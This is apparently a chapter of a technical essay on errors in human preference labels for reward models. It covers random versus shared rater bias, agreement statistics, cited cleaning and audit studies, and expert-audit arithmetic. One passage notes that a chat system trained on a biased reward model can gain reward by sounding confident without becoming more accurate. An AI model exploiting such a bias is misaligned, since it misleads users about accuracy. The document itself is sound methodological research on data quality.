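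Flipped labels mainly increase the amount of data a developer needs. For pairs of responses that are close in quality, the number of labels needed to detect a preference grows as 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the fraction of labels that raters flip. If raters flip a fifth of their labels, the developer needs about 2.8 times as many. Flips also shrink preference probabilities toward one half, and with many responses, no set of scores fits the shrunken probabilities exactly. But if raters compare every pair of responses equally often, the best-fitting scores still rank the responses correctly.

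### Shared errors change what the model learns

Now suppose all the raters like a certain cue, such as a confident tone, whatever the response says. Let r1 and r2 be the true quality of the two responses, c1 and c2 the amount of the cue in each, and b the number of points that one unit of the cue is worth to the raters. They then choose as if the first response's lead were:

(r1 − r2) + b × (c1 − c2)

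The scores that best fit these choices are r + b × c, so the reward model learns to give points for a confident tone. More labels only make its estimate of this bonus, b, more precise. A developer can't tell from the labels that the bonus is a mistake, because raters with good reasons to value the tone would have made the same choices. If the developer then trains a chat system to score higher on this reward model, the system can gain points by sounding more confident without becoming more accurate.

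Not every shared habit has this effect. If all the raters favour the response on the left and the developer randomises the order, a reward model that scores each response separately can't learn the habit, because it has no information about position. In training, the habit behaves like random error.

### How a shared cue can raise agreement

Random label flips always lower agreement. If each rater flips a fraction e of their labels and the order of the responses is random, the flips multiply kappa by (1 − 2e)², which is 0.36 when e is 0.2. A cue that influences all the raters can raise agreement instead. In the table below, one response is better by 1 point, and the cue adds points to the worse one.

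| Points the cue adds to the worse response | Raters who choose the better response | Agreement between two raters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 61% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 27% | 61% |
| 3 | 12% | 79% |
| 4 | 5% | 91% |

A weak cue that favors the worse response lowers agreement because it makes the two responses look closer in quality. When the cue's effect is more than twice the true difference in quality, most raters choose the worse response, and they agree more than they would have without the cue.

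In a real dataset, the cue would sometimes favour the better response. Suppose the better response always leads by 1 point, and the cue adds 2 points to the better response in half the pairs and to the worse response in the other half. The cue then raises average agreement from 61% to 76% and kappa from 0.21 to 0.52, but lowers a single rater's accuracy from 73% to 61%. Majority voting doesn't help where the cue favours the worse response, because a majority of five raters chooses that response 88% of the time.

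The effect depends on how close the two responses are in quality. If the better response led by 3 points, the same cue would lower agreement from 91% to 80%. The danger is greatest when the responses are similar in quality and one has an obviously appealing feature.

### Why a held-out test can reward shared error

Developers usually test a reward model on labels they held back from training, counting how often it gives the higher score to the response that raters preferred. Random errors in those labels make the model look worse than it is. A model that is right on 90% of pairs scores only 74% if a fifth of the test labels are flipped at random.

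If the same raters labeled both the training and test data, their shared errors can make a biased model look better than an unbiased one. The next table continues the example in which the better response leads by 1 point and the cue is worth 2 points.

| | Model that learned only quality | Model that learned quality and the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the better response | 100% | 50% |
| Matches held-out labels from single raters | 61% | 84% |
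| Matches held-out consensus labels from five raters | 56% | 94% |

Consensus labels widen the misleading gap because voting removes random errors that had partly hidden the cue's effect. A developer who chose between these models by held-out score would confidently pick the wrong one.

In *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), Reidsma and Carletta argued that machine learning can tolerate a lot of random disagreement between human labellers but will learn any pattern in it. They tested this on simulated data, where they knew the correct labels. A program generated 3,000 items, each with a feature and one of five labels, and corrupted the labels to imitate a human labeller. The researchers trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the items with corrupted labels and tested it on the other 1,000, against both the corrupted and the correct labels. They repeated this for 200 levels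 of corruption, with kappa between two simulated labellers ranging from 0 to 1, and for eight strengths of the link between feature and label.

When the errors were random, the network learned to ignore much of the noise, so it did better on the real labels than on the corrupted ones. When the labeller instead overused the rarest label, the network learned to overuse it too, and at low kappas its score on the corrupted labels was too high. The kappa below which the score was inflated was about 0.55 for the strongest link between feature and label and above 0.8 for a weak one, so even data that met the strictest usual threshold could give an inflated score.

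In Reidsma and Carletta's simulation, overusing a label lowered kappa, so a low kappa was still some warning of the error. They didn't show that a shared error can raise agreement. In preference data, the danger is greater when a cue that misleads raters also raises kappa.

They also suggest looking for patterns by taking only the items on which two labellers disagree and testing whether their labels are related. This doesn't work for a choice between two responses, because if one labeller picks A, the one who disagrees must have picked B. It also can't detect errors that both labellers make, because the test excludes items on which they agree. Their advice to simulate the suspected error and see how it affects the model is more useful for preference labels.

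### Training only on pairs with high agreement

If random error were the only problem with preference labels, a developer might expect pairs on which raters agreed to produce the best reward model. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this on a public dataset of choices between two AI-written summaries of a Reddit post. They kept pairs labeled by more than one rater and trained a separate reward model on each of four sets of 2,000 pairs: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a sample with a spread of agreement similar to the original data, and a random sample.

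The researchers who originally collected this dataset agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest. Selecting pairs with high agreement therefore mostly selects pairs with an obvious winner.

The reward model trained on pairs with mixed agreement was the most accurate on 1,267 test pairs, and the low-agreement model was clearly the worst. The test pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs, so this result shows which model best predicted the preferences of that pool of raters. If the raters tended to favor some cue, a model would have gained accuracy by learning it.

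Gooding and Mansoor also compared the models' scores with ratings from outside the pool, which experts had given to summaries of news articles. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is similar to Spearman's. The table gives the results for the most accurate version of each model.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Consistency with the source | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
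| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mixed agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The mixed set was best for coherence and relevance, while the high-agreement set was best for factual consistency with the source. The paper warns that high-agreement data may teach a model superficial features, but the data's advantage on factual consistency doesn't fit that account very well. The average correlation across the four qualities was 0.57 for both the high-agreement and mixed models and 0.63 for the random model. The paper gives no margins of error for these correlations, so the safest conclusion is that low-agreement pairs made poor training data and that selecting for high agreement had no overall advantage over choosing at random.

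The researchers then used each reward model to train a small summarising system. They scored the summaries by their word overlap with reference summaries, which is a crude measure but doesn't depend on the raters. The mixed set gave the best result and the low-agreement set the worst.

A mixture of close pairs and pairs with an obvious winner might help because the two kinds teach a reward model different things. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the information a label carries about the difference between two scores is proportional to P × (1 − P), so a label on an evenly matched pair carries about five times as much as one on a pair where 95% of raters would agree. But a model trained only on evenly matched pairs learns which responses are about equally good and very little about what makes one better than another. It can learn that from pairs with an obvious winner, while close pairs show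 how raters trade one quality off against another.

#### The same test in simulated movement

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, ran a similar comparison with a simulated two-legged figure learning to stand, walk or run. Fifty people watched each pair of clips and voted for the better example of the task. Each task has a reward formula written by its designers, so the researchers could avoid the circular test by scoring the finished behaviour without relying on the voters.

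After the first round of voting, they trained separate reward models on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, and 100 chosen at random. A score of 1 means the figure did as well as one trained directly on the designers' formula.

| Training pairs | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
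| Lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Choosing the pairs with the highest agreement did worse than choosing at random on two tasks and about equally well on the third. Choosing those with the lowest agreement again did worst. Only 173 pairs were usable, so the highest- and lowest-agreement sets shared 27 of them, which probably made the difference between their results look smaller than it was.

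Agreement also rose during the full experiment, from a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, without a matching improvement in results. Crowd labels produced better behaviour than labels calculated from the designers' formula in the first round, but worse behaviour after the last. The crowd-trained figure then scored 0.61 for standing, 0.80 for walking and 0.53 for running, compared with 0.96, 0.91 and 0.60 for the formula-trained figure. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people found it harder to guide the figure once its movements came close to the target. They also note that the "walk" it learned from human feedback was a run, with both feet off the ground.

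With 50 votes per pair, random error can explain little of that gap except where the vote was nearly even. The voters may have judged by a different standard from the formula, or the reward model may not have learned from the labelled clips how to score later movements. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and nothing in it suggests that high agreement itself caused the decline.

The trade-off between obvious and close pairs should carry over to language, because it comes from the Bradley-Terry formula, which both kinds of reward model use, and the experiment on summaries found a similar pattern. The size of the effects probably won't carry over, since the reward models in the clip experiment learned from 100 labels per round and the pairs were chosen for being hard to predict. The clip experiment also provides little evidence about the kind of shared error that matters most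 in text. Voters could see everything they needed in the clips, whereas a lay reader of the paracetamol pair lacks a fact that neither response makes easy to notice.

### What reward models do with disputed pairs

Selecting for agreement removes pairs on which raters differ, but most developers keep many of those pairs and give each a consensus label. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to them in MultiPref, the dataset with crowd and expert labels on every pair, and HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset. It counts a pair as disputed if annotators preferred different responses and at least one saw more than a slight difference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were disputed.

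Three of the researchers then read 50 disputed pairs from each dataset and recorded one or more reasons why annotators might have disagreed about each pair.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors or broken output in a response | 14% | 24% |

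Some disputes, mostly in MultiPref, were about whether or how to refuse a request. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes. That fits the table, but the researchers inferred the causes from the text and didn't ask the annotators. When one response is longer than the other, a disagreement might look like a dispute about length when one annotator had missed an error.

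If raters do differ over length, consensus labels exaggerate the majority's preference. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the longer of two otherwise equal responses. A reward model trained on individual labels would learn to score the longer one 0.41 higher. The majority of five raters chooses it 68% of the time, so a model trained on consensus labels would learn a gap of 0.77, nearly twice as large, even though no rater made a mistake.

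Zhang and colleagues tested how far apart reward models score two responses when annotators disagree about which is better. One model, trained to predict the average helpfulness score in HelpSteer2, scored the responses 1.57 points apart on pairs where no annotator opposed the majority's choice. The gap was 1.22 points on disputed pairs and 1.34 on pairs where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. These two gaps were 78% and 85% as large as the first. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, the gap was 0.86.

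In the same study, a small gap between scores did not reliably identify disputed pairs. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49 on a measure where 1 means disputed pairs always have smaller gaps than the rest and 0.5 means the gap is no better than a coin toss. Pairs that annotators agreed were ties also have small gaps, which may have lowered these results. Training on every annotator's label instead of the consensus didn't help, so recording the size of the majority is not enough if the model can output only one number for each response.

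A model that predicts a range of scores for each response did somewhat better at spotting disputes. The researchers' versions reached between 0.58 and 0.65, which is still modest, and predicted annotators' choices about as accurately as ordinary models.

The test pairs were held out from the same two datasets. That suits a test of whether a model can predict disagreement among annotators, but it is a weaker test of whether the model can identify the better response. The models matched 64% to 68% of the annotators' choices in most cases, and a model would have scored higher by learning any liking the annotators shared.

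### Cleaning preference data

Developers can also try to find and fix bad labels before training. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) reviews 13 methods and sets up a common benchmark to compare them. Each method identifies suspect labels with an AI judge, a reward model or a simple rule, then removes or flips them.

Removing every label that contradicts a reward model trained on the labels can make them more or less accurate, depending on the kind of error. If the errors are random and the model has learned the right order, this removes exactly the wrong labels. But in the example with the shared cue, the model scores the worse response higher on half the pairs, so the labels that contradict it on those pairs are the correct ones. Removing the contradicting labels lowers accuracy from 61% to 57%. Flipping them instead lowers it to 50%, and in both cases the resulting labels agree perfectly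 on every pair.

A cleaning method therefore needs information from outside the original labels. The best evidence for this comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a Skywork AI project that collected 40 million public preference pairs, many of them labelled by AI systems, and kept 26 million after cleaning. Fewer than 20 trained annotators first verified a smaller set by hand. They had to check facts with a search engine and could consult AI tools, but they made the final decision themselves.

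The company trained a "gold" reward model only on these verified labels. It trained a second one on labels from AI judges that had seen verified examples. The automatic filter kept a pair's original label if it matched the gold model and either the second model or the AI judges. The company also tried flipping the rejected labels.

People judged random samples of kept and flipped pairs to check the filter. The researchers repeated the check with two of the company's older reward models.

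| Models used as the filter | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Older 8-billion-parameter model | 69% | 57% |
| Older 27-billion-parameter model | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| Second new model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Gold model and second new model | 86% | 92% |

Requiring the two older models to agree added nothing. If their errors had been independent, and each had recognised right and wrong labels equally well, this requirement should have raised the figures to about 82% for kept labels and 73% for flipped ones. The two models seem to have made largely the same mistakes, as a panel of raters might if one cue misled them all. In the new filter, most of the improvement came from the gold model alone, which was trained on checked labels.

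The 86% and 92% may be slightly too high. The paper doesn't report whether the people who judged the samples also produced the gold labels. If they did, or if they had received the same training as the people who did, the check would count the filter's labels as correct where they reproduced shared errors. The same concern applies to the company's internal test set, on which its best model matched human choices 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o.

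Public benchmarks are a more independent test, because most of their labels don't come from the company's annotators. On an early version of the data, Liu and colleagues trained reward models after each of eight rounds of cleaning. By the last round, the average benchmark score was 72.2 with the original labels, 79.0 after filtering and 83.0 when they also flipped rejected labels. Filtering with a reward model and AI judges, but no human-verified examples, reached only 74.2, and flipping added almost nothing.

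The gains extend to questions with a definite answer. On a benchmark of correctness, an eight-billion-parameter model trained on the cleaned data scored 83.4%, while the previous best open model, which was much larger, scored 64.4%. This is good evidence that the project did more than reproduce its annotators' tastes, but the two models also differed in other ways, so we can't credit the filter with all of the improvement.

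Chat systems trained with the new reward models improved as well. One Llama model averaged 33.2 on four tests before this training. Training it with the company's older 27-billion-parameter reward model raised the average to 34.4, while training it instead with the new eight-billion-parameter one raised it to 40.9. AI judges grade tests of this kind and may lean towards crowd preferences, so these scores are weaker evidence of correctness than scores based on an answer key would be.

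A smaller experiment in the same paper isolates the human annotators' contribution. The same people labelled three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, and the researchers measured how much each set improved a reward model with an initial average benchmark score of 71.0.

| What annotators had | Score after training |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what a good response needs | 72.1 |
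| Also search engines, AI tools and a full checking procedure | 74.2 |

The 0.4-point gain in the first row is too small to mean much, because the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before relabelling. Most crowd raters work under roughly the conditions in that row. The same people produced the 3.2-point gain once they could check what they were reading.

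## How published datasets check their labels, and what an expert audit adds

Skywork AI's annotators looked things up, which added outside information to their labels. Other developers' quality checks vary in how much outside information they add. A check is most informative when the people doing it are independent of both the raters and whoever wrote the answer key.

### How three early projects checked their raters

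OpenAI chose the raters for InstructGPT partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. In its 2022 paper, OpenAI reported that these raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A second group from the same labelling companies, who had not taken the screening test, agreed about 77% of the time. Selecting raters who matched the researchers therefore didn't produce unusually high agreement among the raters. The test was a suitable way to find people to stand in for the researchers, but it couldn't reveal the researchers' own mistakes.

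Anthropic's researchers later compared their own choices with those of the raters for its helpfulness and harmlessness data, also published in 2022. The two matched about 63% of the time, which is low, but Anthropic hadn't filtered the raters by agreement. If researchers and raters were equally accurate and made independent errors, each would have been right about 75% of the time. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) lists this dataset as having one annotator per prompt, so nobody can calculate agreement between raters from the published labels.

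*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes stricter checks. About 200 candidates took a test, and the 70 who matched at least 90% of the researchers' answer key were hired. The labelling company's quality team reviewed each batch. The researchers then sampled at least 10% of the batch and accepted it only if they agreed with at least 90% of the sampled labels. They didn't require 100%, partly because of the cost and partly because it might have added their own biases to the data. The hiring test and the final check therefore both measured agreement with the same researchers.

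The raters agreed with one another on 69% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety comparisons. Two raters who agree 69% of the time can match any fixed set of answers at most 84.5% of the time on average. The researchers' approval rate of at least 90% is therefore too high to have come from a blind two-way comparison on the same pairs.

One possible explanation is that the reviewers saw each label and approved any reasonable choice. Dai and colleagues don't say whether the reviewers judged the pairs without seeing the labels. Suppose 30% of pairs are so close that raters split evenly and a reviewer would accept either response. If raters are right 87% of the time on the rest, they agree with one another on 69% of all pairs, and reviewers approve 91% of the labels. The approval rate might also include labels that the company had already corrected.

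### Current practice

Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which Zhang and colleagues introduce in the same paper, contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in five countries. The instructions told raters to rely only on their personal opinion, so there were no correct answers to check their labels against. During the raters' training, 9.4% of tasks were attention tests with only one relevant response. For example, if the prompt asked for a school science essay, the other responses might be about a cruise, a recipe and a joke. Meta removed people who failed at least two tests. A group of 500 raters couldn't start the main task until it had passed 85% of its tests.

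Raters also had to explain some of their choices in writing, and staff at Meta and the labelling company graded samples of these explanations. In the main phase, Meta asked for explanations on 28% of annotations and removed raters who repeatedly gave poor ones, copied text or seemed to be using AI tools. It removed more than 350 raters in all.

These checks suit a dataset of personal preferences because they test whether raters considered their choices, but they don't test whether raters got the facts right. A rater could choose the dangerous paracetamol answer, sincerely explain that it was clear and reassuring, and receive a good grade.

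Community Alignment also has at least ten raters on each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions divide. Ten raters are enough to tell near-unanimity from an even split, but not a 60% preference from a 50% one, because the margin of error is about 30 points.

*CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese benchmark and training set for reward models. The human labels come from 29 professional annotators with degrees, who may use any tool to check facts. Two annotators label each prompt independently and must reach 90% agreement. When they differ, they try to reach a consensus based on the guidelines "rather than personal judgment". If they can't, they pass the case to other teams and finally to the developers. Two further teams each review 30% of the data, and the project tests these reviewers on items whose answers the teams have already agreed on.

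Using different people at each stage should catch many slips. But everyone applies the same guidelines, and the reviewers' answer key comes from agreement among the teams, so a mistake in the guidelines could go unnoticed at every stage.

Wen and colleagues also use a check that needs no answer key. Different annotators compare overlapping groups of three responses to the same prompt. An algorithm finds loops, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and treats the responses in each loop as equally good. The conflict rate was 20% to 22% for human labels and 26% to 32% for GPT-4o's. A ranking without loops can still be wrong, because annotators who always preferred the longer response would never produce a loop. In this project, both the human annotators and GPT-4o did tend to favour the longer response when the difference in length was moderate.

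*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) came closest to an independent check, but only for part of its data. It tests reward models on prompts that combine text and images. The prompts on mathematics and specialist knowledge came from existing test sets with known answers. For each of these prompts, the researchers paired a response that reached the known answer with one that didn't. Three paid experts then read the reasoning in the response with the known answer, and the researchers dropped the pair if most of the experts found a flaw.

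This step removed 40% of the samples. The answer key came from outside the project, and the experts caught faulty reasoning that a check against the key alone would have missed. General prompts had no answer key, only the majority view of three experts.

| Dataset | Who or what checked the labels | Independent of the raters and of the key's authors? |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Researchers, when choosing raters | Of the raters only |
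| Anthropic's 2022 data | Researchers, in a later comparison | Yes, in that there was no key, though the researchers ran the project |
| *Safe RLHF* | Researchers who also wrote the key | Of the raters only |
| HelpSteer3 | Other raters, for the reported agreement of 0.89 | No |
| Community Alignment | Auditors who graded the raters' reasons | Of the raters, but the auditors didn't check which response was better |
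| *CHEEMS* | Colleagues who used the same guidelines | Of the raters only |
| *Multimodal RewardBench* | Existing answer keys and three experts | Yes for known answers, no for general preferences |

### When discussion or new instructions raise agreement

Discussion can make labels more accurate. If one annotator knows that many cold remedies contain paracetamol and tells the other, both can label the pair correctly. But discussion also raises agreement when the more confident or senior annotator wins the argument, whether or not they are right.

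Suppose two annotators each label 80% of pairs correctly, with independent errors. They are both right on 64% of pairs, both wrong on 4%, and disagree on 32%. They then discuss every disagreement until they settle on one label.

| Who prevails in discussion | Final agreement | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always the annotator who is right | 100% | 96% |
| Either, with equal probability | 100% | 80% |
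| Always the annotator who is wrong | 100% | 64% |

The final agreement rate doesn't distinguish these outcomes. The annotators also never discuss the 4% of pairs that they both got wrong. Developers should report agreement from before the discussion, because afterwards the two labels amount to one joint judgement.

New instructions can have a similar effect. Yasunaga and colleagues revised theirs over several pilot rounds, and the share of responses on which all three experts agreed about correctness rose from 61% to 75%. Average agreement between two experts therefore rose from 74% to 83%, since one of the three pairs still agrees when the experts split two to one. For choices between responses, the share without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%.

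The revised instructions asked experts to look for major errors and omissions. This probably improved their judgement in some cases. For example, an expert might previously have accepted "this is a photo of a person" as a detailed caption because nothing in it was false. In other cases, experts seem to have learned a convention from the instructions. Some experts in the pilot had questioned whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil when the picture didn't show which, and the new instructions steered them away from such ambiguous points. That is sensible, but a rule to flag every ambiguous point might have raised agreement just as much.

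If the experts' errors were independent, the rise in unanimity would mean each expert's accuracy increased from 85% to 91%. If the experts mainly learned a convention from the instructions, their accuracy might not have changed. Yasunaga and colleagues report agreement before and after the revision, but not accuracy.

Dai and colleagues raised agreement by asking raters to judge helpfulness and safety separately, so raters didn't have to decide which mattered more. Raters agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to become a serial killer. A full answer is more helpful and a refusal is safer, so a rater giving one overall preference has to weigh helpfulness against safety.

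The researchers' approval rate also rose, from below 80% to at least 90%. This is better evidence than agreement alone, because the researchers were separate from the raters. But the researchers had written guides to teach raters the distinction, so the raters may partly have learned to apply the researchers' definitions.

A developer could test whether new instructions improve judgement by randomly assigning raters to the old or new version and having both groups label the same pairs. The developer would plant factual errors in some pairs and have outside experts who have seen neither version label the rest. If the new instructions improve judgement, raters who use them will find more of the planted errors and agree with the experts more often. If the instructions only teach a convention, those raters will agree more with one another but won't find more errors or agree more often with the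 experts.

A developer could also reverse a rule, telling one group of raters to prefer the shorter of two correct responses and another group to prefer the longer. If agreement rises equally in both groups, the rise can't show that either rule is right. Such a rule is still useful when raters are supposed to follow a company's policy, because a label is then correct if it follows the policy.

When a label changes during discussion, the developer should record the reason. It may be a fact that an outsider can verify, such as "this remedy contains paracetamol", or a convention, such as "we usually choose the friendlier one".

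### Panels of AI judges

Experts are expensive, so some developers now have several AI models label the same data and report how often the models agree. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, used this method for questions on criminal law in Victoria, Australia. They started with 100 expert-written questions, each with a reference answer and a supporting passage. Four language models answered each question six times, each time with a different set of passages, producing 2,400 responses. Three of the six sets lacked the supporting passage, so the right response in those cases was to decline to answer.

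An AI judge recorded whether each response attempted an answer and, if so, whether the answer was supported by the passages, correct according to the reference answer, and complete. A fixed rule turned these verdicts into preferences. When the supporting passage was missing, a response that declined beat one that answered. Otherwise, the response that did better on the first of the four points where the two differed won. The rule produced 1,220 preference pairs from 3,600 comparisons, and the researchers discarded the ties.

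Three other AI judges labelled the same 2,400 responses. When Franzone and colleagues rebuilt the pairs from these judges' verdicts, 91.7% kept the same winner, 1.2% reversed, and the rest presumably became ties. The dataset therefore doesn't depend much on which judge the researchers chose, which is good evidence of reliability.

This agreement is weaker evidence that the labels are correct. Where both sets of verdicts produced a winner, the winners matched 98.7% of the time. If the judges' errors were independent, each judge would have to pick the right response more than 99% of the time to match that often. Such accuracy is plausible when a judge only has to see whether a response declined to answer. For questions of legal correctness, shared errors are at least as likely an explanation as high accuracy. The judges read the same material, and similar models can make similar mistakes, as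 Skywork's two older reward models seem to have done.

The reference answers add outside information because human experts wrote them, which makes the panel more trustworthy than one that votes on which response it prefers. But several judges could still misread the same reference answer in the same way. Franzone and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among AI judges can't replace validation by legal experts, which they leave to future work.

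Lawyers could label a random sample of the pairs to test whether the judges make their errors independently. If a second judge is wrong on most of the pairs that the first got wrong, it adds little to the first judge's labels.

### The arithmetic of an expert audit

In an expert audit, experts label a random sample of the finished dataset without seeing the crowd's labels, and the developer counts the matches.

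Suppose experts label 200 pairs and match the consensus label on 180 of them, or 90%. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, so the true match rate is probably between 86% and 94%.

The size of the dataset hardly affects this margin, so 200 pairs are about as informative for a dataset of 26 million as for one of 40,000. A sample of 50 would give a margin of about 8 points, and a margin of 2 points would take about 800 pairs. These margins apply only to a random sample, so they would be misleading if the labelling company chose the pairs or the experts skipped the ones that took too long.

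A good overall result can also hide unreliable labels in one subject. If 5% of the pairs are about medicine, a random sample of 200 will contain only about ten of them. A developer who needs to know whether the medical labels are reliable should sample them separately.

### Why unanimous pairs need their own sample

Developers often send disputed pairs to a more experienced reviewer. If experts see only those pairs, nobody looks for the errors that all the raters share.

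A random sample may include too few unanimous pairs. If raters are unanimous on 30% of the dataset, a sample of 200 will contain about 60 unanimous pairs, and a 90% match rate on those has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. If 2% of unanimous labels are wrong, 60 pairs have only a 70% chance of including at least one wrong label. With 200 unanimous pairs, the chance is 98%.

The developer can instead draw 200 unanimous pairs and 200 split pairs. The results might look like this:

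| Pairs | Share of the dataset | Experts match the consensus | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 30% | 94% | 3 points |
| Split | 70% | 75% | 6 points |
| Whole dataset | 100% | 81% | 4 points |

The match rate for the whole dataset is the average of the two rates weighted by each group's share of the data, which is 0.3 × 94% + 0.7 × 75% = 80.7%. A simple average would give 84.5%, which is too high because unanimous pairs make up half of the audit but only 30% of the data.

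In this example, unanimity is a useful sign of correctness, as it was for the German TikTok comments. If the match rate were 81% for both groups, unanimity wouldn't help identify which labels to trust. Even if the experts rejected none of the 200 unanimous labels, the true rejection rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

### Why experts must work blind, and in pairs

An expert who sees the crowd's label may accept it too easily. Suppose an expert working alone would be right on 90% of pairs and the crowd is right on 80%, with independent errors. The expert and the crowd would then agree on 74% of pairs. If the expert sees the crowd's label first and accepts it without checking half the time, agreement rises to 87%, although the crowd's labels are no better.

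Even a careful expert may approve a label they wouldn't have chosen, as raters in the MT-Bench experiment often did with GPT-4's judgements. The experts in an audit should therefore not see the crowd's labels, the reward model's scores or whether the raters were unanimous. The developer should mix unanimous and split pairs and randomise the order of the responses.

At least two experts should label each pair independently, because a single expert's errors look the same as the crowd's. Suppose the crowd's consensus matches each of two experts on 90% of pairs. If each pair has one correct label, the experts are equally accurate, and all errors are independent, the rate at which the experts match each other determines what the 90% means:

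| Experts match each other | Accuracy of each expert | Accuracy of the crowd consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 99% | 91% |
| 90% | 95% | 95% |
| 82% | 90% | 100% |

With only one expert, the developer couldn't tell these cases apart. In the last row, every mismatch between the crowd and an expert is the expert's mistake. The experts also need time and tools to check facts, or they may make the same errors as the raters.

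Two experts may disagree often, as they did on half of MultiPref's pairs in Jha's analysis. After both have recorded their labels, they can compare reasons, and a third expert can settle disputes about facts. The experts should also be able to say that neither response is clearly better. If the label is meant to show what readers like, as with the goldfish poems, a new random sample of readers is a better standard than two poetry editors.

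If two experts each audit 400 pairs, they make 800 judgements. Chatbot Arena's experts typically spent at most five minutes on a judgement, and at five minutes each the audit would take about 67 hours. It would cost about $17,000 at the $250 an hour that Yasunaga and colleagues offered their specialists. By comparison, NVIDIA's 40,000 pairs required at least 120,000 ratings.

The experts' reasons can also show what kind of error the crowd makes. In the example above, experts rejected 12 of the 200 unanimous labels. Suppose the crowd chose the more confident response in 11 of those 12 pairs, but in only half of the pairs it labelled correctly. This would suggest that a confident tone misleads the raters, so the developer should give them a way to check facts. The 12 pairs could also become gold questions for new raters. They would test raters on mistakes the crowd is known to make, unlike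 questions chosen because a reward model predicts the answer with high confidence.
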